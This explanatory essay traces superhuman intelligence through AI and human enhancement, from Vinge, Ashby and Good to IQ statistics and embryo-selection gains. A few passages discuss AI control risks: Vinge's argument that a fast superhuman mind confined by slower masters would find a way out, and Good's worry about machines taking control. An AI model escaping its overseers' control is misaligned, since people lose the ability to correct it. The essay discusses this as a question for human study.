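# Human enhancement and artificial intelligence as two routes to superhuman intelligence

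## The idea that humans or machines could surpass present human intelligence

Superhuman intelligence is ability that greatly exceeds that of the most capable humans in nearly all intellectual work, whatever the mind is made of. People might reach it by building machines that think better than they do, or by changing themselves. Human intelligence enhancement, or "enhancement" for short, is any technical means of raising a person's intellectual ability above what it would otherwise have been, such as selecting embryos or connecting brains to computers. The two approaches can be combined, and for several decades the same small group of writers repeatedly wrote about both.

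### Vinge's four routes

The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) named four ways in which technology might create minds greater than ours in *Technological Singularity*, an essay he first presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. A computer might "wake up" with superhuman intelligence. A large computer network might do so together with its users. The interface between a person and a computer might become so intimate that the user would count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might also find ways to improve the brain itself. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification (IA), as a counterpart to artificial intelligence (AI). Some later authors use the term for biological methods too.

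Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He chose calendar years because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year promises for thirty years. He based the dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but nobody knew how much hardware a mind needs. He reports that most participants at an August 1992 workshop accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machines would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range falls just inside that one. One minority at the workshop thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the hardware might fall short by a factor of ten billion.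 Nobody had built a greater-than-human intelligence by 2005, as Vinge expected, and 2030 is still about four years away. This reasoning gives no date for the biological route, which doesn't depend on the hardware trend.

Vinge saw the number of routes as a further reason to expect that one would work. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four had an independent 30% chance. The probability that at least one would succeed would then be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. But three of the four need better hardware. If those three succeeded or failed together, the probability would drop to 1 − 0.7², or about 51%. Vinge himself wrote that they might fail together if hardware performance levelled off because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement requires. The four routes therefore justify less confidence than four independent ones would. Their number also doesn't indicate which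 kind of superhuman mind would arrive.

Vinge used the term "Singularity" for the point at which minds greater than ours begin to drive events and our models of the future stop working. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled John von Neumann speaking of technology approaching a "singularity" in human history, but Vinge read von Neumann as talking about ordinary progress that kept speeding up. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the Singularity. He argued that natural selection tests a solution by letting animals live or die with it, while humans can run trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater mind would run its trials faster still, and one problem it could work on is how to make a mind greater than itself.

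### Amplifying human thought

The history of intelligence amplification begins with W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) proposed that solving a problem is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of "appropriate selection". For example, solving a number puzzle means selecting one number from all the possible numbers, and answering an intelligence test question means selecting the right word from all the words a child knows. If intellectual power is the ability to select well, anything that amplifies selection also amplifies intellect.

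A person can amplify selection by working in two stages, first selecting a device that then does further selecting. Ashby's example is a water bath that must be kept at a steady temperature. It needs correcting 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year, and each correction is a choice between warmer and cooler, which is one bit of information. Suppose the owner instead builds a thermostat, and building it takes 1,000 bits of selection. In a year, the thermostat makes 36,500 bits of correct selection, about 36 times as much as went into building it. The extra selection comes from outside sources, chiefly the temperature of the water itself, just as a crane driver lifting a locomotive draws power from coal or oil.

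Ashby described his proposed machine in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956). He had already built a small one, the Homeostat, from four boxes of components that acted on one another through feedback. Whenever its four needles strayed from their central positions, the Homeostat switched to new settings from a table of random numbers, and it stopped switching once the needles were stable at the centre. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings without working out in advance which would keep the needles stable. He used this to answer the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select.

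A harder objection is that the search for a solution could take too long. If a problem has a thousand components and each can take a hundred values, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any machine to try. But if each component can be settled separately, 100,000 trials are enough, which would take a little over a day at one per second. The time needed therefore depends on whether real problems can be divided into parts that can be solved separately. Ashby thought that social and economic problems often could be, but admitted that nobody had explored the question properly.

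Ashby, who gave intelligence amplification (IA) its name, had little faith in finding cleverer people. He compared looking for a new Archimedes to the Romans looking for stronger slaves. The great gain in physical power came when Watt turned to sources outside the muscles. This is an early argument against relying on human biology. Ashby's amplifier was also a separate machine that would solve problems its makers could not, so under Vinge's later division between AI and IA, it looks more like AI.

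In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that human brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly". People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. In 1957 he had kept a record of his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form. He acknowledged that one person's record of himself was limited evidence, but it made clear how much work a computer could take over without being intelligent.

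Licklider saw the amplification of human intelligence through partnership with computers as a temporary stage on the way to AI. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines could not do much thinking of military value by themselves until 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

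Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned the idea into a research programme. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he defined his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as he needs to, and solve it. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained human with his tools, language and methods. To show how much the tools matter, Engelbart's team tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. They wrote more slowly, and their writing was larger and less precise. Engelbart suggested that a civilization with only such pencils would have kept fewer records, worked out fewer long arguments, and ended up with different ideas.

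Engelbart first rejected Ashby's phrase "intelligence amplifier" because he did not plan to improve anyone's brain. He later accepted it because a person and their tools together show more intelligence than the person could alone. The distinction matters for human enhancement because an implant or an edited gene stays with the person, while Engelbart's architect, who designs a building at a computer screen, loses most of the gain when he walks away from it. Engelbart also recommended a feedback loop that includes people, in which they pursue the quickest gains first and use them to achieve the next ones, starting with improvements to computer programming.

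### What an IQ score measures

Ashby observed that a workman with an engine commands a thousand horsepower, though his muscles supply about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. This works as a figure of speech but not literally, because an IQ score shows how a person compares with others and can't be multiplied like horsepower.

An intelligence quotient (IQ) shows how a person ranks within a population. Test designers test a large sample of people, set the average score at 100, and scale the other scores so that one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, equals 15 points. If scores follow the bell curve, about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. About one person in 44 scores above 130, one in 740 above 145, and one in 32,000 above 160. The scale has no true zero and doesn't count units of intelligence, so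 an IQ of 150 doesn't mean that someone is 50% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100.

One of Ashby's premises was that human intellect has firm bounds, as muscle does. In support, he pointed to a chart of adult IQ scores with nobody above 200. But on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, roughly one person in 76 billion would score 200 or higher, and only about eight billion people are alive. The chart would therefore show nobody above 200 whether or not biology imposes a limit near that score, so it can't establish the limit, though Ashby may have been right that one exists.

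Ranks are still useful for describing changes to people. Strong enhancement means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points or more. A gain of 30 points would take an average person to a level that one in 44 people reach today, and a gain of 50 points to a level that one in 2,300 reach. The comparison has to be with today's population because if everybody gained 30 points, test designers would recalibrate their tests to make the average 100 again. The scale does not work for minds well outside the human range. In 1993 Vinge guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence, and full marks would not show how much more the two could do together.

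### Good's intelligence explosion

The other half of Vinge's synthesis is the idea that machines themselves could surpass human intelligence. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) described how machines could come to surpass us. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence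 explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

The opening steps of Good's argument are nearly true by definition, because a machine that beats every human at everything intellectual also beats every human at designing machines. The explosion needs an extra assumption about how the gains change from one generation to the next. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches two units. If the additions stay the same size or grow, the total has no ceiling. Nothing in Good's argument, including his definition, establishes which of these would happen. The additions would shrink in the scenario Vinge sketched, in which hardware levels off. Good was wrong about the timing, since he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build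 a machine with superhuman intelligence within the twentieth century.

The reasoning also applies when the designers are human. Sufficiently enhanced people could improve the methods of enhancement, and the next people to benefit could improve them further. Engelbart's plan already followed this pattern. The two routes differ mainly in how long each round takes. A redesigned computer program can be running the same day, whereas a child with edited genes takes decades to become a scientist.

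Good's claim about a last invention held only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already written that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. AI researchers now use the term alignment for the problem of making an AI system's aims match what its makers or humanity intend. Good still wanted the machine built, and his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Vinge thought Good had passed over the most disturbing part, which was that such a machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

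Good's condition also assumes that people could understand a docile machine's explanation of how to control it. These people would be unenhanced humans, with today's range of ability, including those who decline enhancement or cannot get it. The early writers left three questions open. The first is whether unenhanced humans could understand what greater minds did, or the world those minds made. The second is which route would arrive first, and Licklider's "10 or 500" years reflects how little anyone knew. The third is whether humans who had raised their own intelligence would be safer than machines. Vinge had hoped to find that they would be, but he finished his essay unsure.

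## What would count as superhuman intelligence

Whether a mind greatly exceeds the most capable humans in nearly all intellectual work depends on who the most capable humans are, how many kinds of work count, and how large the lead must be. Good's ultraintelligent machine only had to far surpass every individual human. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses a stricter standard, describing artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. Other writers require much less, so a scientist with edited genes, a research institute and a brain simulated on fast hardware can each meet one definition and fail another.

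### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind while arguing that nobody could keep one safely confined. The first, which he called "weak superhumanity", is a human-like mind that runs faster. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoners would surely find a way out within a few years, as they experienced time. The second, strong superhumanity, is a mind better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He couldn't say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he thought it a better basis for guesses about the future than weak superhumanity.

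The dog example shows that speed can't supply an ability a mind lacks altogether, but not that humans lack any such ability. A person with a pencil, paper and enough time can carry out any procedure a computer can, which no dog could do. A fast enough person could therefore, in principle, work through every step of a greater mind's reasoning. He might still not understand it, just as a clerk can copy a proof in a language he can't read.

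The philosopher Nick Bostrom kept both of Vinge's kinds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and added a collective kind. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence, which is close to Vinge's strong superhumanity, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

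Bostrom sets different baselines for his forms of superintelligence. A fast mind has to be much faster than one person, while a group has to beat everything that now exists, including companies and scientific institutions. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, explains his argument that the forms are good at different tasks but that each could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast mind could spend subjective centuries designing a better one. If each form can produce the others, it matters little in the long run which arrives first. But the argument assumes that the fast mind is already capable of designing a better one, which a dog's mind would not be at any speed.

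*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosophical analysis of Good's argument, treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a mind that only runs faster doesn't count as more intelligent. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) likewise separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. Vinge and Chalmers disagree about speed because they were asking different questions. Vinge wanted to know whether people could control a superhuman mind, and a fast one could escape. Chalmers wanted to know whether each generation of machines could design a more intelligent one, which speed alone doesn't guarantee.

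### How far beyond the best human

Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to the average human, "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it, people will build AI and soon extend it to AI+, which will soon lead to AI++. The last step depends on his proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He accepts that the thesis could be false, for example because more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

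The mouse comparison also needs a scale that measures distances between minds, because "as far beyond" means nothing on a scale that only ranks them. Chalmers acknowledges that someone could rescale any measure, perhaps by taking logarithms, so that his argument fails. One of his remedies is to require a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, but that needs a measure with a true zero, and nobody has one. His other remedy is to drop general intelligence and compare particular capacities, such as programming or some kind of reasoning. This is easier to apply, but a machine's excellence in one field is weak evidence about its abilities in others. Although people who are good at one kind of intellectual work tend to be good at others, Chalmers warns that these correlations may not hold in artificial systems.

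Enhanced people are still human, so if they counted towards the human maximum, they would raise the threshold as they approached it. Chalmers therefore fixes the baseline at current human standards. He counts people with brain implants or technologically extended minds as artificial, which allows them to reach AI+, but he doesn't settle whether an enhanced but wholly biological brain also counts as artificial. Two equally able people could get different labels because one had an implant and the other had edited genes, so comparing the two routes requires a definition based only on ability.

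Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, had also used present humans as the baseline. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human can reach without new technology. The three capacities he lists are healthspan (the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion. Someone still vigorous at 170 would therefore be posthuman even with an ordinary intellect. Cognition includes special faculties such as understanding music or humour, so one extraordinary faculty might be enough. This definition requires as large a margin over present humans as the definition of superhuman intelligence does, but in far fewer capacities. Every human with superhuman intelligence would therefore be posthuman, though many posthumans would not have superhuman intelligence.

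### The arithmetic of extreme scores

IQ might seem to offer a way to quantify the margin. On a normal curve, about one person in 740 scores above 145, which is three standard deviations above the mean. About one in a billion scores 190 or higher, which is at least six standard deviations above the mean. That would be about eight of the roughly eight billion people alive.

No test could identify those eight. If test designers set their scale by testing 2,000 people, they would expect two or three of them to score above 145 and probably nobody above 160, so any higher score would be extrapolated from the people they tested. If IQ shows a person's rank among everyone alive, the scale also has a maximum of about 195, which is the IQ of the top-ranked person in a population of eight billion.

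An IQ of 250 would be ten standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, about one person in 1.3 × 10²³ would score that high, so we would expect to find one only in a population about 16 trillion times the size of today's. No existing group of people could be used to calibrate such a score, and nobody knows how hard the questions would have to be to measure it. Some very high scores in older books were calculated differently, by dividing a child's mental age by their actual age. A precocious child could score 200 that way while being far less rare than the bell curve implies.

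A claim of seven standard deviations above the average, or an IQ of 205, is a little more informative. About one person in 780 billion would rank that high, so a world of eight billion has about a 1% chance of containing one. Such a person would probably outrank everybody alive, but the rank doesn't show by how much. The claim can also be about genetic causes. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants, and an embryo could in principle carry enough favourable variants to score seven standard deviations above the average. Even if the score were right, predicting a matching level of ability would assume that the effects keep adding up in a range where nobody has observed them.

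If men's heights average 175 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7, a man seven standard deviations above the mean is 224 centimetres tall. Intelligence has no unit like the centimetre, so seven standard deviations above its mean does not correspond to a definite amount. The bell curve's estimate of how rare such intelligence would be is also doubtful, because a curve that fits ordinary people can fail at the extremes, where other causes take over. For height, the curve predicts that practically nobody will reach 224 centimetres, yet several men have been taller, and Robert Wadlow, an American whose pituitary gland was overactive, reached 272.

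### Four hard cases

If superhuman intelligence meant reaching a certain score on a written intelligence test, Vinge's scholar with a good workstation reached it in 1993. But psychologists designed these tests to predict what unaided people can do elsewhere, and the scores become unreliable predictors when a computer supplies the memory and calculation. The scholar herself isn't superhuman, because she loses the gain when she leaves her desk, as Engelbart's architect does. The pair isn't superhuman either if the baseline includes tools, as Bostrom's does. His posthuman must exceed what people can do without *new* technology, so whatever a scholar can do with an existing computer is within the human maximum.

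That answer holds only for a particular date, because the tools keep improving. Genewein and colleagues describe AI runs that have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. A scholar who orders such a run has a far greater output than any mathematician of 1993, but if she can't contribute to the proofs, the added ability belongs to the machine. We need evidence from teams of people and machines to know whether they can do better than the machine alone.

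A large company can do things that no individual can, such as designing an airliner. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys experiments in which groups mostly outperformed individuals. In one from 1932, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than people working alone. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had caught the error. Larger groups didn't always do better than smaller ones. In a 1952 experiment with problems like twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs. These studies generally compared groups with individuals of similar average intelligence, so they provide little evidence about how groups compare with the most capable humans, who set the threshold for superhuman intelligence. When a problem depends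 on one difficult idea, a company may do no better than its best employee.

A reader who commented on the AI Impacts survey proposed a stricter test. When a strong chess program makes a move that looks like a mistake, an ordinary player should assume that the program is right. People don't have to assume the same of a corporation, whose share price often rises when it dismisses a chief executive whose errors many investors had recognised for years. Another commenter replied that this kind of superiority is relative, and that a market may make better judgments than a company because it draws on many more people. That is a fair reply, but the company still isn't superhuman, because individuals can find better plans for it. Companies are also slow. The guide to Bostrom's chapter points out that a shop can stop a thief only as fast as one employee can, unless it has planned its response in advance.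 No present company can meet Bostrom's standard for collective superintelligence, and DeepMind's standard requires a superintelligence to outperform large organizations.

A population of von Neumanns is harder to classify. Suppose that John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and computer science, was a one-in-a-billion talent, and that somebody raised a million people as able as he was. Each would be within the human range, so none would be posthuman. But there would be 125,000 times as many of them as the eight expected in today's population, and together they might well outperform every existing organization.

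Whether a million von Neumanns would cross the collective threshold depends on how discovery grows with the number of able people. PhilGoetz, a commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He estimated that the number of scientists rose by about as much, so the total hardly changed. He blamed poor organization and the limited attention that scientists can give to one another's work. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries had already been made, and that each of his experiments on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, was much harder than the one before. PhilGoetz's figures come from lists of important advances, and if the compilers gave each period similar space, the total would look flat whatever scientists achieved. His data also concern adding more scientists, not making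 each of them abler. Even so, the figures are a reason not to assume that a million von Neumanns would discover a million times as much as one. If the group did cross the threshold, it would have superhuman intelligence even though no single person did.

The last case is a human mind that runs a thousand times faster, perhaps as a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer model that thinks as a particular brain did. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom, who wrote that an emulation running at ten thousand times normal speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a thousand times normal speed, a four-hour afternoon would provide 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The speed would help only with work that can be done by thinking, because a month-long experiment would take more than 80 years of the mind's own time.

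A sped-up copy of a human mind is weakly superhuman for Vinge and a speed superintelligence for Bostrom. For Chalmers, its intelligence depends entirely on whose mind was copied. A fast copy of an average person would finish work faster than any expert if the average person could eventually learn to do it, but it would fail on problems that this person could never solve. A fast copy of von Neumann would fail on few such problems. It would greatly exceed the most capable living people in nearly all purely intellectual work, at least if judged by what it gets done in a year.

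### Extending the human range and leaving it

In a 2008 essay, Bostrom imagines a person whose enhancements eventually take them beyond the human range. At first the person concentrates better, remembers names and follows longer arguments. Bostrom notes that these gains are still "within the natural human range", and that the person can share in human culture and find people to talk to. By their 170th birthday, the person and other enhanced people share a language for thoughts that unenhanced humans could not have.

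Enhancement extends the human range when it gives more people the abilities that the best already have, or raises the maximum somewhat. It exceeds the range when it produces abilities so far beyond the best unenhanced person that no training or existing tool could make up the difference. The number of IQ points gained doesn't determine which has happened. A gain of 50 points would take an average person to 150, a level that about 3.4 million living people already reach. The same gain would take someone from 145 to 195, the level of the most intelligent person alive, and someone from 160 to 210, where the scale no longer describes anybody. Even that person might be only somewhat better than today's best, which would not count as superhuman.

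Chalmers suspected that enhancement that keeps a biological core would be at best a first stage, because the speed of neurons and the architecture of the brain would eventually limit it. If enhancement keeps people within or near the present range of ability, there is some evidence of what to expect, because researchers can study how comparably able people alive now reason, cooperate and use power, but nobody has observed a human mind outside that range.

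## How far genetic selection and editing could raise human intelligence

Children of the same parents differ in intelligence partly because each egg and sperm carries a different random half of a parent's genes. Embryo selection makes use of these differences, and it is the only form of genetic enhancement that companies openly sell today. The parents first create embryos through in vitro fertilization (IVF). After about five days, an embryologist takes a few cells from each embryo, a laboratory reads their DNA, and a company uses it to calculate polygenic scores. The parents then choose which embryo to transfer to the womb. Embryo selection doesn't change any genes, so the couple could have had the same child by chance without it.

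### The expected gain from choosing an embryo

The average gain from embryo selection depends on how much siblings differ, how well the genetic score predicts those differences, and how many embryos there are to choose from.

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, so about half the variance in IQ is between families and half is among siblings within a family. Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, siblings vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of 15 × √½, or about 10.6 points.

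No score predicts all of that variation. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company that sells embryo screening, says its newest intelligence score predicts about 19% of the variance among siblings. That means the correlation between the score and the siblings' actual ability is about 0.44 (the square root of 0.19). The variation that parents can predict therefore has a standard deviation of 10.6 × 0.44, or about 4.6 points.

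If someone draws ten numbers at random from a bell curve, the highest will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For five draws the figure is 1.16, and for two it is 0.56. The expected gain from choosing the top-scoring embryo, compared with choosing one at random, is therefore:

gain = (expected best of *n* draws) × (sibling spread) × (accuracy of the score)

For ten embryos this gives 1.54 × 10.6 × 0.44, or about 7 IQ points, and for five about 5. The formula includes the score's accuracy because the parents choose only on the part of ability that the score predicts. Other influences on the child's intelligence are as likely to be unfavourable as favourable, so on average they add nothing to the gain.

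Nucleus advertises a number twice as large. When its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced the company's Vitruvian models in September 2026, he wrote that the intelligence model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points", according to Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts news articles. But MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026), an Italian news report, says that the company's technical document defines the figure as the gap between the highest and lowest predictions in a hypothetical batch of ten embryos. Parents would gain the full 14 points only if they would otherwise have picked the embryo with the lowest prediction. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, the lowest of ten draws is on average as far below the mean as the highest is above it, so choosing the top embryo over an average one gains half the gap, as Nucleus acknowledges in its whitepaper.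 The formula gives a gap of 14.2 points for ten embryos and 10.8 for five, and Nucleus's figures are 14.3 and 10.8.

Although the average gain is 7 points, the result for any one family would depend heavily on chance, because the part of a child's ability that a score of this accuracy doesn't predict has a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. About a quarter of the children chosen from batches of ten embryos would be less intelligent than the average of the siblings their parents could have had. Between two embryos, the higher-scoring one would become the more intelligent child about 64% of the time. In a batch of five, the top-scoring embryo would become the most intelligent child a little under 40% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

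Many couples also have fewer than ten embryos to choose from, and some embryos will not lead to a birth. If the top-scoring embryo fails to implant, the parents have to use the next one. If each of ten embryos has a 50% chance of producing a baby, the parents are in effect choosing from about five, and the expected gain falls from 7 points to about 5. For a couple with only two viable embryos, the expected gain would be less than 3 points.

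### How accurate the scores are

The gain rises with the square root of the variance that the score explains, so doubling the gain requires a score that explains four times as much. Karavani and colleagues (2019), writing in *Cell*, estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and about 3 with ten. Under the formula, those gains imply a score that explains roughly 4% of the variance among siblings. Nucleus's figure of 19% would account for the whole difference between the company's estimate and the 2019 one.

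Better scores based on common genetic variants could not raise the gain much further. In *Embryo selection*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen calculated from genetic studies that common variants explain at least 33% of the variance in intelligence scores, which would cap the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at about 9 points. With the scores available in 2016, he put the actual gain at about 3 points. Nucleus says its score already captures about 62% of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability. A score that captured all of it would raise the 7-point gain to 7.1 ÷ √0.62, which is also about 9 points. This agreement suggests that Nucleus's claims are consistent with earlier research, but it doesn't confirm them. Better intelligence tests or data on rare variants could raise the ceiling somewhat.

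Herasight, a competitor that screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ, makes a similar claim. One of its scientists said in 2025 that customers could raise their children's IQ by up to 9 points (Fechtel 2026, *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*). The Astral Codex Ten post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives a range of 6 to 9 points. With a score as accurate as Nucleus's, a gain of 9 points would take about twenty embryos, an unusually large number for one couple. With only ten, the score would have to explain about 30% of the variance among siblings, considerably more than Nucleus's does.

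Companies can overstate the accuracy of a polygenic score by testing it on unrelated people. Children whose parents went to university often inherit variants that are common among graduates, and they also grow up with more books and money, so a score can reflect the effects of the home as well as the genes. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, an opinion article, raises this problem about polygenic scores in general. Embryos from one couple would all grow up in the same home, so only the differences among siblings matter for selection. The historian Emily Merchant, in an article from UC Davis, says the most recent score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings.

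Both companies say they have dealt with this problem. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large database of British volunteers' genetic and health data. *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, published in Aporia, reports that Herasight's score works almost 90% as well within families as between them, though Aporia is a partisan magazine and not an independent tester. These are the right tests, and if the results hold up, intelligence scores lose much less accuracy among siblings than Merchant's education score does.

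Nucleus's 19% is based on the Biobank's verbal-numerical reasoning test, which measures only part of what a full IQ test does. The company also adjusted its result upwards to allow for the test's unreliability. That's reasonable if the aim is to predict underlying ability, because random errors in a test make any predictor look worse than it is. But it means that its predictor explained less than 19% of the variance in people's actual results, and that the 19% depends on the company's estimate of the test's reliability.

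The Infinitesimal's blog post *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* cites a 2022 analysis of 813 traits in which the average polygenic score explained only 1.6% of the variance, while a model with only age, sex and fine-scale ancestry explained 7.5%. These results are a good reason to doubt polygenic prediction in general, but an average over 813 traits is weak evidence about intelligence, for which researchers have since collected far more data. By comparison, Nucleus says its height score explains 43% of the variance within families.

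In September 2026, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, the National Advertising Division (NAD), recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims about its IVF service. NAD's recommendations are not court orders, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that NAD found the company had overstated its accuracy for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. NAD concluded that the company's evidence did not establish that the service could identify the embryo with the highest IQ in a group. According to MeteoWeb, NAD reasoned that an average benefit across a large population doesn't show that a test can reliably rank the four or five embryos of a real couple.

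NAD and Nucleus can both be right, because they describe different quantities. Selecting embryos with a score can raise the average by 5 points even if the score fails to identify the most intelligent of five embryos more than 60% of the time. NAD published its decision about a week before Nucleus launched Vitruvian, so it apparently did not assess the new score or the 14-point claim.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already announced in December 2025 that two of its committees considered polygenic screening of embryos unproven and not ready for clinical use (ASRM 2025). The committees' full opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), assesses only screening for disease. It says that doctors should not select embryos for traits such as intelligence, but it declares the subject outside reproductive medicine and doesn't examine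 the evidence on it. It reports that polygenic scores account for 5% to 10% of the variation in disease, which doesn't contradict Nucleus's figure of 19% for intelligence.

Several of the committees' other objections apply to both. IVF often produces too few embryos for a ranking to matter. Researchers built the scores mostly with data from adults of Western European descent, who grew up decades before the children now being selected will. The committees also call for studies that follow people who were selected as embryos into later life. Nobody has yet tested a group of adults whose parents selected them for intelligence, so the gain of 5 to 7 points is a prediction based on existing siblings.

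The ancestry problem can eliminate the gain. A polygenic score mostly uses marker variants, which are easy to measure and tend to be inherited along with nearby variants that affect the trait. Which markers go with which of these variants differs between populations, so a score that works in one may fail in another. Merchant says the education score explains almost none of the variance among people of colour. If an intelligence score failed in the same way, the accuracy term in the formula would be close to zero, and so would the gain, however many embryos a couple had.

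### Selecting from many embryos, or many times

A gain of 7 points is less than a quarter of the 30 needed for strong enhancement. In 2014, researchers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated what more intensive selection could achieve. The middle column below shows the main results from their table. Their figures for a single round match the formula if the part of ability that parents can select on has a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings. This would be true if half the variance in IQ came from genetic effects that add up, and a genetic score measured all of them perfectly. The right-hand column uses a standard deviation of 4.6 points, which Nucleus's stated accuracy implies.

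| Selection | Shulman and Bostrom | At Nucleus's stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 points | 7.1 points |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 points | 11.6 points |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 points | 15.0 points |
| Best of 10, five generations in a row | under 65 points | under 36 points |
| Best of 10, ten generations in a row | under 130 points | under 71 points |

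Parents would need close to 20,000 embryos to gain 30 points from a single round of selection, even with a perfect score. At Nucleus's stated accuracy, they would need around ten billion. In the middle column, going from ten embryos to a hundred adds about 7 points, and going from a hundred to a thousand adds only 5.5.

Repeated selection works much better because each generation mixes the genes again. The best embryo of one batch can have a child with the best embryo of another, and their offspring will vary around a new and higher average. With ordinary parents this would take centuries. Shulman and Bostrom considered a way to do it in a laboratory:

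1. Scientists create a batch of embryos and pick those with the highest scores.
2. They take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. They combine the eggs and sperm from different embryos to make a new batch.
4. They repeat the process until the scores are high enough, and only then transfer an embryo to a womb.

Choosing one embryo in ten over five rounds requires 50 embryos from each line, which is far easier than making 20,000 at once. The gains in the table are upper limits because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that later rounds depend on.

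The second step, making eggs and sperm from stem cells, has not ybeen achieved in humans in a form that can produce a healthy child. Scientists in Japan have bred mice from eggs that they grew from stem cells, but the human version is harder. According to Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the main bottleneck is giving the cells the right epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that help determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm have special patterns of these marks, and an embryo that starts with the wrong pattern may not develop normally. Scientists do not fully understand which patterns are needed or how to produce them in a cultured cell.

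Tsvi Benson-Tilsen advocates human enhancement as a response to the dangers of AI, and he wants to create many people seven standard deviations above the average. His survey covers methods ranging from gene editing to brain implants and better research habits. He labels the numbers in his summary table, which compares the methods, as made up, but he supports his main estimate for genetic engineering with a calculation.

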